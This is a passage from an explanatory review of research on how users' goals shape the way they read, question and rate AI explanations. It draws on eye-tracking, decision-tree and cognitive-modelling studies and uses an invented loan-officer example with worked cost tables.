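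This effect could work against a loan officer's goal of verifying. The documents that would reveal a wrong income figure, such as a payslip, are outside the explanation, just as the shift plan is outside the AI's advice. An officer who reads a written reason more closely and the payslip less closely may be less likely to find the error.

Explanations don't always draw people away from the evidence. In *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior*, Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) tracked the gaze of 40 people as they used a mock fact-checking system to judge claims about COVID-19. For each claim, the system listed five news articles, the reputation of each source and whether each article supported the claim, then combined these into a verdict. In one version, users could adjust the reputations and the articles' stances with sliders and see the verdict change.

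People looked more at the interactive version and spent longer reading the original articles when they used it. In both versions, they looked most at the headlines and much less at the AI's verdict. They fixated more often on claims whose truth was uncertain than on claims that were clearly true or false. Similarly, people in the student study spent longer on the AI's advice when it left them with a conflict to resolve. But Shi and colleagues always asked people to judge whether the claim was correct, so their study shows an effect of the interface and of the claims, not of the user's goal. They did not reward accuracy or speed, and they propose time limits and rewards for accuracy as a next step.

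### The missing experiment

A limited literature search found no study that gave users different goals and tracked their gaze on the same AI explanation. The evidence that goals direct gaze comes from studies of charts, maps and advertisements, while the AI studies described here varied the explanation or the interface. The effect probably carries over to AI explanations, since people also read them to find an answer, but its size is unknown.

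The design of the scatterplot experiment could be adapted to measure how goals affect attention. Researchers could show loan officers the same screen with the applicant's file, the weights and a counterfactual, and ask them to verify the decision in half of the cases and advise the applicant in the other half. If CUE is right, the officers should look more at the weights and the file when they verify, and more at the counterfactual when they advise. If they looked at the brightest bar or the longest text regardless of the instruction, the effect of goals on attention would be too weak to play the role that CUE gives it.

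## How the explanation goal changes what users ask and what they find a good explanation

Two loan officers who look at the same parts of a screen may still ask different questions about it and be satisfied by different answers. Researchers can study these differences without an eye tracker, by asking people what they want to know and how good they find an explanation. But people may want information that wouldn't help them, or approve of an explanation they haven't understood.

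### What users say they want

In a table, Hoffman and colleagues match users' questions to the goals behind them. For example, people who ask how the system works want the satisfaction of understanding it, while those who ask how much effort it will take want to get their work done.

In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) took ten explanation goals from earlier research and asked 32 lay people to select, rank and comment on forms of explanation that would serve these goals. The study used four situations: buying a house, using a self-driving car, checking one's risk of diabetes and preparing for an exam. The table gives some of the needs the researchers identified, with loan examples added for comparison.

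| Explanation goal | Information that participants needed | What this might be for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far to trust the AI | Its performance, capability and standing, and the important attributes | How often the bank's model is right |
| Detect bias | Evidence that it works equally well for minority groups | Error rates for different groups of applicants |
| Resolve a disagreement with the AI | Grounds for verifying the decision, and sometimes the input | The weights, next to the payslip |
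| Tell similar cases apart | The attributes on which they differ | An approved and a refused file side by side |
| Improve one's own outcome | Attributes that one can control | A debt that the applicant could pay off |
| Write a report | A summary of the key factors | Two sentences for the file |

The first two goals require information about the model's record over many cases. Even a clear heatmap, list of weights or counterfactual for one application doesn't include this information. Jin and colleagues therefore say an explanation may have to include the model's performance and the data behind it.

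Unlike Hoffman and colleagues' table, their list doesn't separate the event that makes someone look at an explanation from what the person then wants. They list an unexpected prediction as a goal, alongside detecting bias. But a surprising refusal only gives the officer a reason to look at the explanation. She may then want to find an error in the file or learn something new about credit risk. Writing a report is closer to a task goal, since the report is part of the user's own work.

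People in different positions can also want different things from the same prediction. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that estimates the price of a house. The seller may look at the explanation to find out how to raise the price, while the estate agent may want to know why the estimate differs from her own. The seller needs to know about attributes she can change, such as the state of the kitchen. The agent might learn more from an attribute nobody can change, such as the distance to a school, if she gave it less weight than the AI did.

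Jin and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier proposal by Lim and colleagues, which linked types of explanation to just three goals: narrowing down causes, generalising and learning, and predicting and controlling. They object that the proposal is mainly conceptual and lacks evidence from users. Their own study provides some, but it records what 32 people thought they would need in imagined situations, so it doesn't show whether the information would have helped them.

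### Which questions people choose

In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) assigned people goals and let them choose what to ask. A decision tree predicted whether a person had a high or low risk of coronary heart disease, using facts such as age, cholesterol and smoking. The analysis covers 89 people who gave valid responses. Each pretended to be three patients in turn, with a different goal for each: to understand the AI's reasoning, to change the predicted outcome or to keep it.

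The AI predicted a high risk for one patient, a 57-year-old overweight man who didn't smoke. The initial explanation gave the path through the decision tree: men between 43 and 60 with high total cholesterol and borderline HDL (the "good" cholesterol) are at high risk. Participants rated an explanation like this one, then chose at least three of six follow-up questions. If they asked what would change the result for this man, they learned that either lower total cholesterol or an optimal HDL level would make the prediction low risk.

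The table shows how often participants chose each question in the three compulsory rounds. The figures in brackets are their average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how useful the answer was for the goal.

| Follow-up question | Goal: understand | Goal: change | Goal: retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would change the result? | 63 (6.05) | 79 (6.27) | 60 (6.15) |
| What would leave it the same? | 29 (5.86) | 28 (5.82) | 55 (5.95) |
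| What if one factor changed? | 44 (6.05) | 67 (5.39) | 48 (6.04) |
| Why not the other result? | 48 (5.81) | 31 (5.68) | 30 (6.07) |
| Which factors does the AI use? | 34 (6.09) | 33 (5.27) | 38 (5.89) |
| Which factors does it not use? | 49 (6.10) | 29 (5.10) | 36 (5.83) |

Participants chose the question about what would change the result most often under all three goals. When they wanted a different result, 79 of the 89 participants chose it, whereas random choice would have given each question about 45 choices per goal. Other choices varied more with the goal. Participants asked what would leave the result the same about twice as often when they wanted to keep it. Interest in the factors the AI ignored was highest when they wanted to understand its reasoning.

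Maruf and colleagues attribute the popularity of the first question to a general curiosity about alternative outcomes, even those with no direct bearing on the goal. But the question is relevant to all three goals. A patient who wants to stay at low risk needs to know which changes to avoid because they would put her at high risk. A patient who wants to understand the prediction learns which factors it depends on. However, when Maruf and colleagues ranked the questions by a method that takes the order of people's choices into account, the question about keeping the result came first for people who wanted to keep it.

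The goal affected usefulness ratings less than it affected which questions participants chose. The answers differed reliably in usefulness only when the goal was to change the result. Under that goal, the answer about what would change the result scored 6.27, against 5.12 for the initial explanation. The what-if answer was rated lower than the question's popularity suggests, because the answer depended on which factor the participant picked. It scored 5.91 if the factor lay on the path that led to the prediction, and 4.85 if it didn't and the answer was therefore that changing it would make no difference. The table combines these two cases. Participants rated only the answers to questions they had chosen, which may have made the ratings more alike. For example, most of those who saw no point in the list of unused factors never rated it.

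These results are weaker evidence about goals than they seem, because Maruf and colleagues tied each goal to one patient. The goal of retaining the result was always paired with a low-risk patient, and each of the other two goals was paired with a different high-risk patient. People may therefore have asked different questions because of the patient's cholesterol or the prediction. Maruf and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to swap the goals between patients in future work.

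They also argue for tailoring explanations to goals because each person's choices overlapped only partly from one goal to another. The overlap was between 0.34 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives weight to order. But the study has no figure for how much a person's choices would overlap if the goal stayed the same and only the patient changed. Some people may have chosen fairly arbitrarily, especially as they had to ask three questions. People asked a fourth in only 5 percent of cases.

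The goal of changing a prediction can also differ from what a real patient wants. According to one of the answers, the 57-year-old man could start smoking without changing his prediction, because the tree didn't consider smoking for someone with his age, sex and cholesterol. This answer describes the model accurately but would be terrible medical advice. A patient who asks how to get a better result presumably wants a healthier heart, and a counterfactual explanation helps with that only to the extent that the model's factors cause heart disease.

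### When the result is a surprise

In a separate experiment, Maruf and colleagues studied people whose expectations differed from the AI's prediction. Participants played the director of a childcare centre or a sales representative at a telecommunications company. For each case, they guessed the outcome, saw the AI's prediction and compared two explanations of it. The basic explanation gave the path through the decision tree. The other began with what someone might have expected and then explained why the prediction was different.

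For example, children who already have good childcare are usually more likely to go on a waiting list (54 percent) than to get a priority place (11 percent). The longer explanation included this, along with an exception: children with good childcare were almost certain to get priority if their health was average and their parents had challenging jobs.

In the telecommunications cases, participants who had guessed a different outcome, or couldn't decide, preferred the longer explanation in 39 comparisons and the basic one in 6. When participants had guessed correctly, their preferences were almost even, at 78 to 72. In the childcare cases, participants preferred the longer explanation whether or not they had guessed correctly. The longer explanation averaged about 60 words and the basic one 29, and people may like more detail, but length alone can't explain why the preference in the telecommunications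 cases depended on the guess.

This fits Jin and colleagues' report that users who agree with the AI may not need an explanation, while those who disagree want one to verify the decision. It also fits the longer times that Spillner and colleagues found after a disagreement. But Maruf and colleagues did not assign surprise at random, so the cases that people misjudged may have been harder or stranger than the rest.

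### Leake's case for judging explanations by their purpose

A goal can affect which information people look for, and it may also affect how good they find an explanation they already have. The computer scientist David Leake argued this in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (Leake, 1991), long before the current research on explainable AI. He imagines a company that went bankrupt for two reasons, bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can use the explanation about taxes, because she can lower them but can't choose a company's managers. A shareholder in a company in a low-tax state has more use for the explanation about management.

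Leake argues that an explanation has to select among causes because real events have too many to list. The bankruptcy also depended on competitors, consumer demand, the company's cash reserves and the bankruptcy laws, among many other things. Leake thinks the explanation should select the causes that give the person the information she needs. The same applies to AI models with hundreds of inputs, where a user given a complete list of weights would still have to find the few that matter to her.

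Leake built a program, ACCEPTER, to apply this idea to news stories such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. It worked as follows:

1. ACCEPTER read a story and compared each new fact with its existing beliefs and expectations.
2. When a fact conflicted with them, it retrieved possible explanations from a library of earlier cases and common patterns.
3. The user chose an explanation and told the program its purpose, such as predicting similar events or preventing them.
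4. ACCEPTER traced the chain of causes in the explanation and tested whether any of them had the properties that the purpose required.
5. If it found suitable causes, it accepted the explanation and listed them. Otherwise it reported what was wrong.

The tests covered nine properties of a cause, including whether it was unusual, still in effect and repairable. Different purposes called for different combinations. To repair a device, for example, a user needs a cause with all three of these properties. To work out why an expectation failed, the user needs only an unusual cause. In the Challenger disaster, that cause was the cold weather. The design of the booster rockets also contributed to the explosion, but it had caused no disaster on earlier launches, so it didn't explain why this launch was different.

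A refused loan applicant may be able to reduce their debt but not raise their income. Maruf and colleagues similarly considered what a person can change. Their heart-disease explanations left out any change that would require the patient to be a different age or sex.

In *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations* (1990), Leake argued that such tests show what to add to an inadequate explanation, whether an explanation made for one situation will work in another, and when an incomplete explanation is good enough. For example, a busy officer who wants to know only whether the model read the income correctly can stop once she has found that figure.

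ACCEPTER shows that a program can apply these criteria, but not that people judge explanations the same way. It handled only about 20 simple stories, and its users had to supply the purpose. Leake left it to future research to determine how a surprising event leads to a particular goal.

His theory also allows for purposes unrelated to truth. He describes a film scene in which a used car stalls during a test drive, and the salesman says he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake. The explanation is false, but it suits the salesman because it hides the car's condition and makes the car sound cheap to run.

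### Ratings of the same explanation under different goals

In *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations* (2015), the psychologists Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo tested whether people rate explanations by their usefulness for a goal. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (2017) reports the same two experiments in more detail and adds a third.

In the first experiment, 412 people read about 16 invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism with light-seeking receptors that make it rise to the ocean's surface during the day, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants then rated an explanation of why a particular glenta rises to the surface. They saw one of four kinds:

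- **Formal:** it is a glenta, and glentas do this.
- **Mechanistic:** its receptors make it rise.
- **Functional:** rising helps it to replenish its oxygen.
- **Circular:** some things can rise to the surface.

Participants rated the explanations from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Before rating them, most participants learned that they would also have to make predictions about new organisms and objects. One group would base its predictions on a new item's category, a second on its internal causes, and a third on its needs or purpose. The kind of prediction they expected to make determined what they could use from the explanation, so it gave them an explanation goal in CUE's terms. A fourth group had no predictions to make.

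| Participants expected to predict from | Formal | Mechanistic | Functional | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 | 2.04 |
| Causes | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 | 1.85 |
| Function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 | 1.97 |
| No prediction | 3.04 | 6.76 | 7.22 | 1.63 |

People rated the formal, mechanistic and functional explanations about half a point higher when the explanations supported the expected prediction than when they didn't. Everyone had read the same facts, so differences in knowledge can't explain this. But the effect was small compared with people's general preferences. Averaged over all groups, mechanistic explanations scored 3.5 points higher than formal ones.

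The match between goal and explanation was also imperfect. Mechanistic explanations did as well with people who expected to use categories as with those who expected to use causes, and did worse only among people who expected to use functions. Functional explanations likewise did worst among people who expected to use causes. Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that thinking about causes and thinking about functions compete with each other. If so, a goal may make unsuitable explanations seem worse as well as making suitable ones seem better. Comparisons with the group that had no predictions to make don't settle this, because the supplement, *Contextual Utility Affects Explanation Evaluation*, reports both increases and decreases, with no consistent pattern across the experiments.

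The second experiment tested whether the goal had merely changed how people understood the question. "Why does it rise?" could mean why it rises rather than sinks, or why this organism rises when others don't. Vasilyeva and colleagues therefore spelled out the alternative (it might not have risen) and gave 496 people new goals as museum assistants. The effect reappeared for mechanistic and functional explanations but was not reliable for formal ones. Another 317 people, nearly two-fifths of those who took part, failed a memory check and were excluded, so the results describe fairly attentive readers.

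The third experiment, with 246 people, is relevant to CUE's claim that goals work through attention. In one version, participants played a guessing game and saw feedback showing that either causes or functions led to much better guesses. In the other, they picked the feature of a product that was harder or easier to remember. This drew their attention to causes or functions without making either more useful.

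The memory task had a stronger effect than the guessing game on which features people picked, but it did not affect how they rated the explanations. The guessing game did affect ratings, with mechanistic explanations scoring 7.97 when causes had proved useful and 6.78 when functions had. People did not rate functional explanations higher after feedback that functions were useful.

This suggests that a goal can change how people judge an explanation, and not only by changing what they notice. CUE's diagram does not include such an effect. The evidence is not strong, because the difference between the two versions was only marginally significant (p = 0.098) and the experiment inferred attention from the features people picked instead of tracking their gaze.

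Vasilyeva and colleagues relate their results to a dispute in philosophy. Some philosophers define a good explanation by its form, for instance as a valid argument from laws of nature, and leave little room for context. Others, such as Bas van Fraassen, hold that what counts as an explanation depends partly on the context of the question. The experiments support the second view as a description of how people judge explanations. They don't refute the first, because a complete explanation of the glenta's behaviour might include both its receptors and its need for oxygen, and a goal might only affect which part people want to hear.

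### From ratings to decisions

The explanations in these experiments were about invented organisms and products, and did not come from an AI. Vasilyeva and colleagues gave participants the facts in advance, so nobody had to wonder whether these explanations were true. A loan officer, by contrast, has to ask whether the weights reflect what the model computed, and whether the model was right. In the second experiment, participants also judged how likely other explanations were to be true. Their goals had no detectable effect on those judgements, but this task came at the end, when the influence of the goals may have worn off.

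A high rating also doesn't show that the reader understood the explanation or could use it. Someone may rate a mechanistic explanation highly because she expects to need information about causes, and still make poor predictions with it. The ratings in Maruf and colleagues' study have the same limitation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues, by contrast, measured whether people could predict the AI's answer or change that answer by changing an input.

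Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat explanation as communication and model the decision that the listener faces. In their philosophical theory, an explanation is better the more it helps the listener decide well, which makes Leake's idea more precise. Like the experiments with glentas, the theory concerns explanation in general, but its central idea applies easily to the refused loan.

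Suppose one refusal in ten rests on a mistyped income. Upholding such a refusal costs the bank 20 units, and reopening any file costs 3. Without an explanation, the verifying officer does best to uphold every refusal, at an average cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units per file. Now suppose she can spot every mistyped income by comparing the weights with the payslip. She then reopens only those files, at an average cost of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units per file, so the weights are worth 1.7 units per file to her.

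A counterfactual about the applicant's debt has no value to this officer, even if she finds it clear, because it wouldn't reveal the mistyped income and so wouldn't change her decision. The calculation leaves out the officer's time. If comparing the weights with the payslip took time worth more than 1.7 units per file, she would do better not to read the weights.

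## How users trade accuracy against time in reading an explanation

An officer with forty files may decide that comparing weights with a payslip takes too long. As part of their study of rules and weights, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computational model called CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model). It simulates a user who knows several ways to read an explanation and picks the one with the best balance of accuracy and time.

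### The value of a reading strategy

CoXAM gives each reading strategy *s* a value:

V(s) = U(s) − γE[T(s)]

U(s), the utility, is the chance that the strategy succeeds. Success means giving the same answer as the AI when the user has to predict its output, or choosing a change that flips the output when the user has to change it. T(s) is the time the strategy takes, and E[T(s)] is its expected, or average, value. γ (gamma) is the opportunity cost of time spent reading and reasoning, measured as the chance of success the user would give up to save one second. A γ of 0.01 per second means giving up one percentage point of accuracy for each second saved.

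Suppose a careful strategy is right 80 percent of the time and takes 12 seconds, while a quick one is right 70 percent of the time and takes 5 seconds. γ determines which strategy has the higher value.

| γ per second | Value of careful reading | Value of quick reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 | 0.70 − 0.025 = 0.675 |
| About 0.014 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 |

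Careful reading gains 0.10 in accuracy for 7 extra seconds, so it ties with quick reading when an officer values a second at about 0.014 in accuracy. An officer who values a second less than that should read carefully, and one who values it more should read quickly.

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, had proposed the same kind of formula for human reasoning in general. In their account, people learn from experience how accurate and how slow each strategy tends to be on a given kind of problem, and choose accordingly, since working out the benefits and drawbacks of every strategy would often take longer than using the most accurate one. There is some evidence for this outside AI. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players' thinking times reflected both the benefit of further thought and the downside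 of using up time.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues don't use CUE's terms, but their formula can represent both kinds of goal. The explanation goal determines what counts as success in U, and the task goal of saving time enters through γ. The formula also allows for stopping early, which CUE's diagram leaves out.

### Seven ways to read weights and rules

To find out which strategies people use, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked the 24 students in their first study to think aloud. An AI classified wines or mushrooms as "Type 1" or "Type 2", so that the students couldn't rely on what they already knew about wines or mushrooms. The factors or the decision tree stayed the same from case to case. The table applies the seven strategies to the refused loan.

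| Task | Strategy | Explanation | What an officer would do with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Approximate calculation | Weights | Multiply the main attributes by their factors and see roughly whether the total is above zero |
| Predict | Feature attribution | Weights | Notice that income is low and debt is high, and expect a refusal without doing the sums |
| Predict | Tree traversal | Rules | Compare income with the first threshold, follow that branch to the next attribute, and continue to the end |
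| Change | Inverse calculation | Weights | Divide the gap of 0.2 by the income factor of 0.04 and add $5,000 |
| Change | Inverse feature attribution | Weights | Raise the income until the application seems good enough |
| Change | Threshold crossing | Rules | Move one attribute just past a threshold in the tree |
| Change | Availability heuristic | Either | Make the same change as in an earlier file |

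Even the students who calculated took shortcuts. One dismissed the contributions of two attributes as mere fractions, and another only compared the rough sizes of the contributions. Shortcuts like these work when the total is far from zero. A third student found the sums too complicated and couldn't decide when the total was close to zero.

The strategies also differed in how well they worked after the explanation disappeared from the screen. Students who relied on feature attribution had a general sense of the direction in which attributes influenced the prediction, and could keep using the strategy from memory. Nobody managed inverse calculation without seeing the factors. Students who remembered a decision tree sometimes recalled the wrong attribute or threshold. One compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72.

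Users who rely on the availability heuristic reuse the change they made last time, which takes almost no effort but may not work in the present case. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found, in an experiment with 99 participants that did not involve AI, that people also repeat their earlier choices when they are short of time.

### Memory, evidence and control

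CoXAM has three parts. The first is a memory that stores an explanation as small separate facts, such as "the factor for alcohol is 10". Each fact has an activation that rises with every use and fades with time, and the simulated user can recall the fact only if its activation is above a threshold. Ignoring random noise, a factor read once 100 seconds ago has an activation of about −2.3, and one read four times around then has an activation of about −0.9. With a threshold of −1.5, the simulated user would recall only the second factor.

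This part of the model gives one reason why trees are hard to remember. A list of six weights has six facts, and a user who forgets one can still add up the other five. To follow a path through three levels of a tree, she has to recall ten facts: an attribute, a threshold and the next branch at each level, and then the final label. If she had a 95 percent chance of recalling each, she would recall all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

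The second part turns evidence into a choice. For weights, CoXAM adds up the contributions the user considers and divides the absolute value of the total by the sum of their absolute values. Contributions of 3, 2 and −1 give 4/6, or 0.67, which is fairly strong evidence. Contributions of 3, −2 and −0.5 give 0.09, because they nearly cancel.

The simulated user then goes over this evidence, with some random error, until she is sure enough to answer. Psychologists call this a drift-diffusion process. The more effort she makes, the surer she has to be, which makes her slower but more reliable. If the evidence is 0.5 and the noise is 1, doubling the effort from 1 to 2 raises her chance of following the evidence from 73 to 88 percent but takes 3.3 times as long. Each further gain in reliability takes more time than the last. CoXAM also adds one second for each item she reads and two for each calculation,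 and assumes that she answers at random 5 percent of the time.

The third part, the controller, is a small neural network that chooses the strategy, the effort, and which attributes to consider. It learned by trial and error on four other datasets, with V(s) as its reward. Like the people in Lieder and Griffiths' theory, it chooses based on what has tended to work well before, without evaluating every option in advance.

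When Bin Rawshan and colleagues raised γ in simulations of the prediction task, the controller used fewer attributes and its accuracy fell. This resembles the case of the hurried officer with forty files.

A second result is close to the invented example. When simulated users could see the wine explanations, those who relied on feature attribution matched the AI in 75.5 percent of cases and took 11.2 seconds, while those who used tree traversal matched it in 72.1 percent and took 8.7 seconds. Feature attribution was therefore 3.4 percentage points more accurate but 2.5 seconds slower, so the two strategies would tie at a γ of about 0.014. For participants who had learned both explanations, CoXAM favoured tree traversal because it was faster. But the difference in accuracy is only about one and a half times its standard error, so the true tie could be well above or below 0.014.

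### Predicting the AI's answer

In the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues assigned each of the 340 participants to rules, weights or a hybrid that switched between the two at random. Participants first predicted the AI's output 40 times and learned its answer after each prediction. They could see the explanation in some trials but had to rely on memory in others. The AI gave each of its two answers half the time, so guessing would score 50 percent. The explanation agreed with the AI in 90 percent of cases, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90 percent.

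With the rules in view, people predicted the AI's answer correctly for 78.7 percent of the mushrooms, compared with 63.9 percent from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 percent. Weights made no significant difference to accuracy when they were in view. On wine, people who had learned the weights did nearly as well from memory, at 72.3 percent, as those who could see the rules.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalise than rules, which fits the wine results and the account of memory above. But the same pattern would appear if people made little use of the weights even when they could see them. This may have happened with mushrooms, where people who could see the weights scored 65.6 percent, about the same as people trying to remember a tree. The mushroom data contain more nonlinear relationships, which a tree can represent better than a sum,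 so neither form was better overall.

Using a deeper tree or showing six factors instead of three had no significant effect. People who saw six factors may have used only the largest few, as some of the students did. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) similarly argues that how simple an algorithm is to think about matters more than how simple it is to compute.

### Changing the AI's answer

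Participants then tried 40 times to change the AI's answer by altering one attribute as little as possible. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6 percent of attempts with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. For mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the two forms.

Predicting an output and changing it require different reasoning, even with the same explanation. An officer can predict the refusal by knowing only that the total is below zero, and rough sums are often enough for that. To reverse it, she has to choose an attribute, decide whether to raise or lower it, and work out by how much. Even moving the attribute to its limit may not be enough, as one student found after lowering a wine's alcohol to its minimum.

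A decision tree gives the user exact thresholds, which ought to help with this task. But while the user follows only one path to make a prediction, changing the case can move it to another part of the tree, where the answer may be the same. CoXAM's simulations indicate that users of the rules relied on the availability heuristic in about 43 percent of trials, even though it was the least accurate strategy.

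The explanation itself seems to have caused much of the failure on wine. When simulated users moved a wine just past a threshold in the tree, the tree's answer changed in 61.3 percent of cases, but the AI's answer changed in only 33.2 percent. The gap was much smaller for inverse feature attribution with weights (55.8 against 50.3 percent). The tree was a simplified copy of the AI, and the two switched answers at different points. Larger changes worked better in the simulations, but participants had been instructed to make small ones. They also got no feedback in this part of the study, so they couldn't discover the problem. An officer who advises an applicant to reach exactly $50,000 could make the same mistake even if she read the explanation correctly.

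The percentages for the two tasks are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of the predictions right but there is no equally easy way to find a successful change. People also always did the prediction task first, so they were more practised but perhaps more tired when they tried to change the output. Still, the study varied the explanation goal, since the same people used the same explanation for both purposes, and the form of explanation that helped most with one did not always help most with the other.

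### Earlier tests of verifying, predicting and changing

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), 600 participants checked meals or medicines recommended for imaginary aliens. The explanation was a set of rules, for example that an alien wants vegetables when it is sad. Participants had to decide whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules and the alien's circumstances. The verifying officer has a broader task because she also has to check the facts in the file.

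Each extra line in the explanation added between three and four seconds to response time, and each newly defined concept added about five to eight. Accuracy changed much less. Narayanan and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they suggest that this is why harder explanations slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. In CoXAM's terms, the instruction corresponds to a low γ. But no participants were told to put speed first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the task goal contributed.

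That study tested only verification. The follow-up by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared three tasks with the same kind of rules:

- **Simulation:** choose a recommendation that would satisfy the alien.
- **Verification:** decide whether a given recommendation would satisfy it.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether a given change in circumstances would alter the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation.

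People answered the counterfactual questions least accurately in all six experiments and most slowly in five. These questions took them an estimated 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions. One likely reason is that people had to apply the rules twice, before and after the change. People were usually slower on verification than on simulation but at least as accurate, perhaps because verification needed only a yes or no, which people can guess correctly half the time. The results come from 367 of 900 recruits because Lage and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took too long.

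These counterfactual questions differ from CoXAM's because the experimenters chose the change and the participants only judged its effect. Users in the "counterfactual simulation" test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also predicted the AI's output for an altered input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term the same way for language models, but with a changed question instead of a changed attribute. These tests are closer to forward simulation on a second input, and a person could do well on them without being able to tell an applicant what to change. Narayanan and colleagues had described counterfactual reasoning in the harder sense of identifying changes that would produce a different output, but left it for future work.

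### How well CoXAM fits

Bin Rawshan and colleagues adjusted CoXAM to each participant and compared its average accuracy with people's across 12 conditions, which varied the dataset (two), the type of explanation (three), and whether the explanation was in view. When the task was to predict the AI's output, CoXAM's averages had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ones and were typically within about two percentage points of them. When the task was to change the output, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was about 5.5 points.

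This is a good match for averages, but the model had already been given the same participants' choices, so it was not predicting the behaviour of new people. It predicted individual choices much less well. Over 40 predictions, a model that treated every choice as a coin flip would have a negative log-likelihood of 27.7, where lower is better. CoXAM scored between 18.9 and 21.5, which means it typically gave the answer a person chose a probability of about 58 to 62 percent. It beat the three simpler models that Bin Rawshan and colleagues used for comparison, but 8 of the 14 results for those models were worse than coin flips.

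CoXAM did better at predicting which of the six attributes people would change. It gave their actual choice a probability of about 27 to 41 percent, compared with 17 percent for a random pick.

### CoAX and users who ignore the explanation

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes a related model that has no penalty for time. Its simulated users remember earlier cases and expect the AI to treat a new case like similar earlier ones. CoAX covers only the task of predicting the AI's outputs. It compares two types of weights explanation for single decisions: importance scores, which show how much each attribute counted towards the decision, and attribution scores, which also show whether it counted for or against.

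After think-aloud sessions with 20 students, 335 people took part in the main study. Those who saw attribution scores mostly added up the evidence for each answer. Those who saw importance scores used more varied strategies. CoAX matched 37 to 39 percent of their sessions to a strategy of working out which answer each attribute supported, which importance scores don't show, and then adding up the evidence. It matched another 22 to 35 percent to a strategy of looking at a few favourite attributes and ignoring the scores.

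Users may ignore an explanation because they are short of time, but one student in the think-aloud sessions used the importance scores a lot at first, then stopped because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong. In CoXAM's formula, the expected U of reading the scores had fallen for this student, but γ need not have risen. A shorter explanation might help a hurried officer but would do little for one who no longer believes the explanation is useful.

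CoAX is no more certain than CoXAM as a description of what people think. It assigns one strategy to each session of 18 trials, so it can't show someone switching halfway through. It gave people's choices a higher probability than three machine learning models did, but two of those models did better with attribution scores on a measure that penalises adjustable parameters. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that researchers still need to test whether people change strategy when their task changes.

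### Nobody varied the cost of time

The main weakness of CoXAM as evidence about task goals is that Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated γ from people's answers instead of manipulating it. Everyone received £7 for a session that took 51 minutes on average, with no bonus for speed or accuracy. The flat payment may itself have encouraged people to hurry, but everyone had the same incentive. *When time is money* (1996) describes experiments that did vary both the cost of delay and the stated goal, though for choices made without AI.

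A high estimate of γ is also hard to interpret, because accuracy in the simulations fell when γ rose, when reasoning became noisier and when memory got worse. Someone who often answers wrongly could be hurried, careless or forgetful. Reading times would help distinguish these causes, but CoXAM uses assumed times for reading and calculating, and was not meant to match people's response times precisely.

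The sample leaves out many of the people for whom the trade-off may matter most. Another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried, failed the comprehension questions at the start. Some of them probably had trouble with the explanations, and others may have rushed through the tutorial because their time was worth more to them.

Finally, success in CoXAM means matching the AI, whether or not the AI is right. The AI was correct on 85.0 percent of test wines and 78.2 percent of test mushrooms, so a user who predicted it perfectly would still misjudge more than a fifth of the mushrooms. Likewise, if the loan officer correctly predicted the model's three mistaken refusals among her forty files, those predictions would count as successes in CoXAM.

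## When users check the AI's answer and when they accept it

A loan officer needs time to check whether a refusal is right, but she can accept the AI's answer in a second. If her task goal is to finish the pile of applications, she will want to save that time. If she also wants to verify the AI's answers, the more time she spends checking, the fewer applications she can finish.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes her situation as a choice between accepting the AI's answer, verifying it and doing the task alone. In this account, people weigh the effort and time each option takes against the benefit of a correct answer, usually without being aware of it. This is the trade-off in CoXAM's formula, applied to the whole decision. People overrely when accepting seems like the best option. That would explain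 why explanations did not reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments, where checking the explanation was often about as much work as doing the task.

The invented refusals illustrate this. As before, one in ten rests on a mistyped income, upholding one of those costs the bank 20 units, and reopening a file costs 3 units. The example now also counts the officer's time, at 0.3 units a minute on a quiet day and 1.2 units a minute when she has forty files. It assumes that every way of checking reveals every mistyped income.

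| What the officer does | Minutes | Average cost per file, quiet day | Average cost per file, forty files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Compare the weights with the payslip | 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Work through a long written reason | 8 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Assess the whole file alone | 10 | 3.3 | 12.3 |

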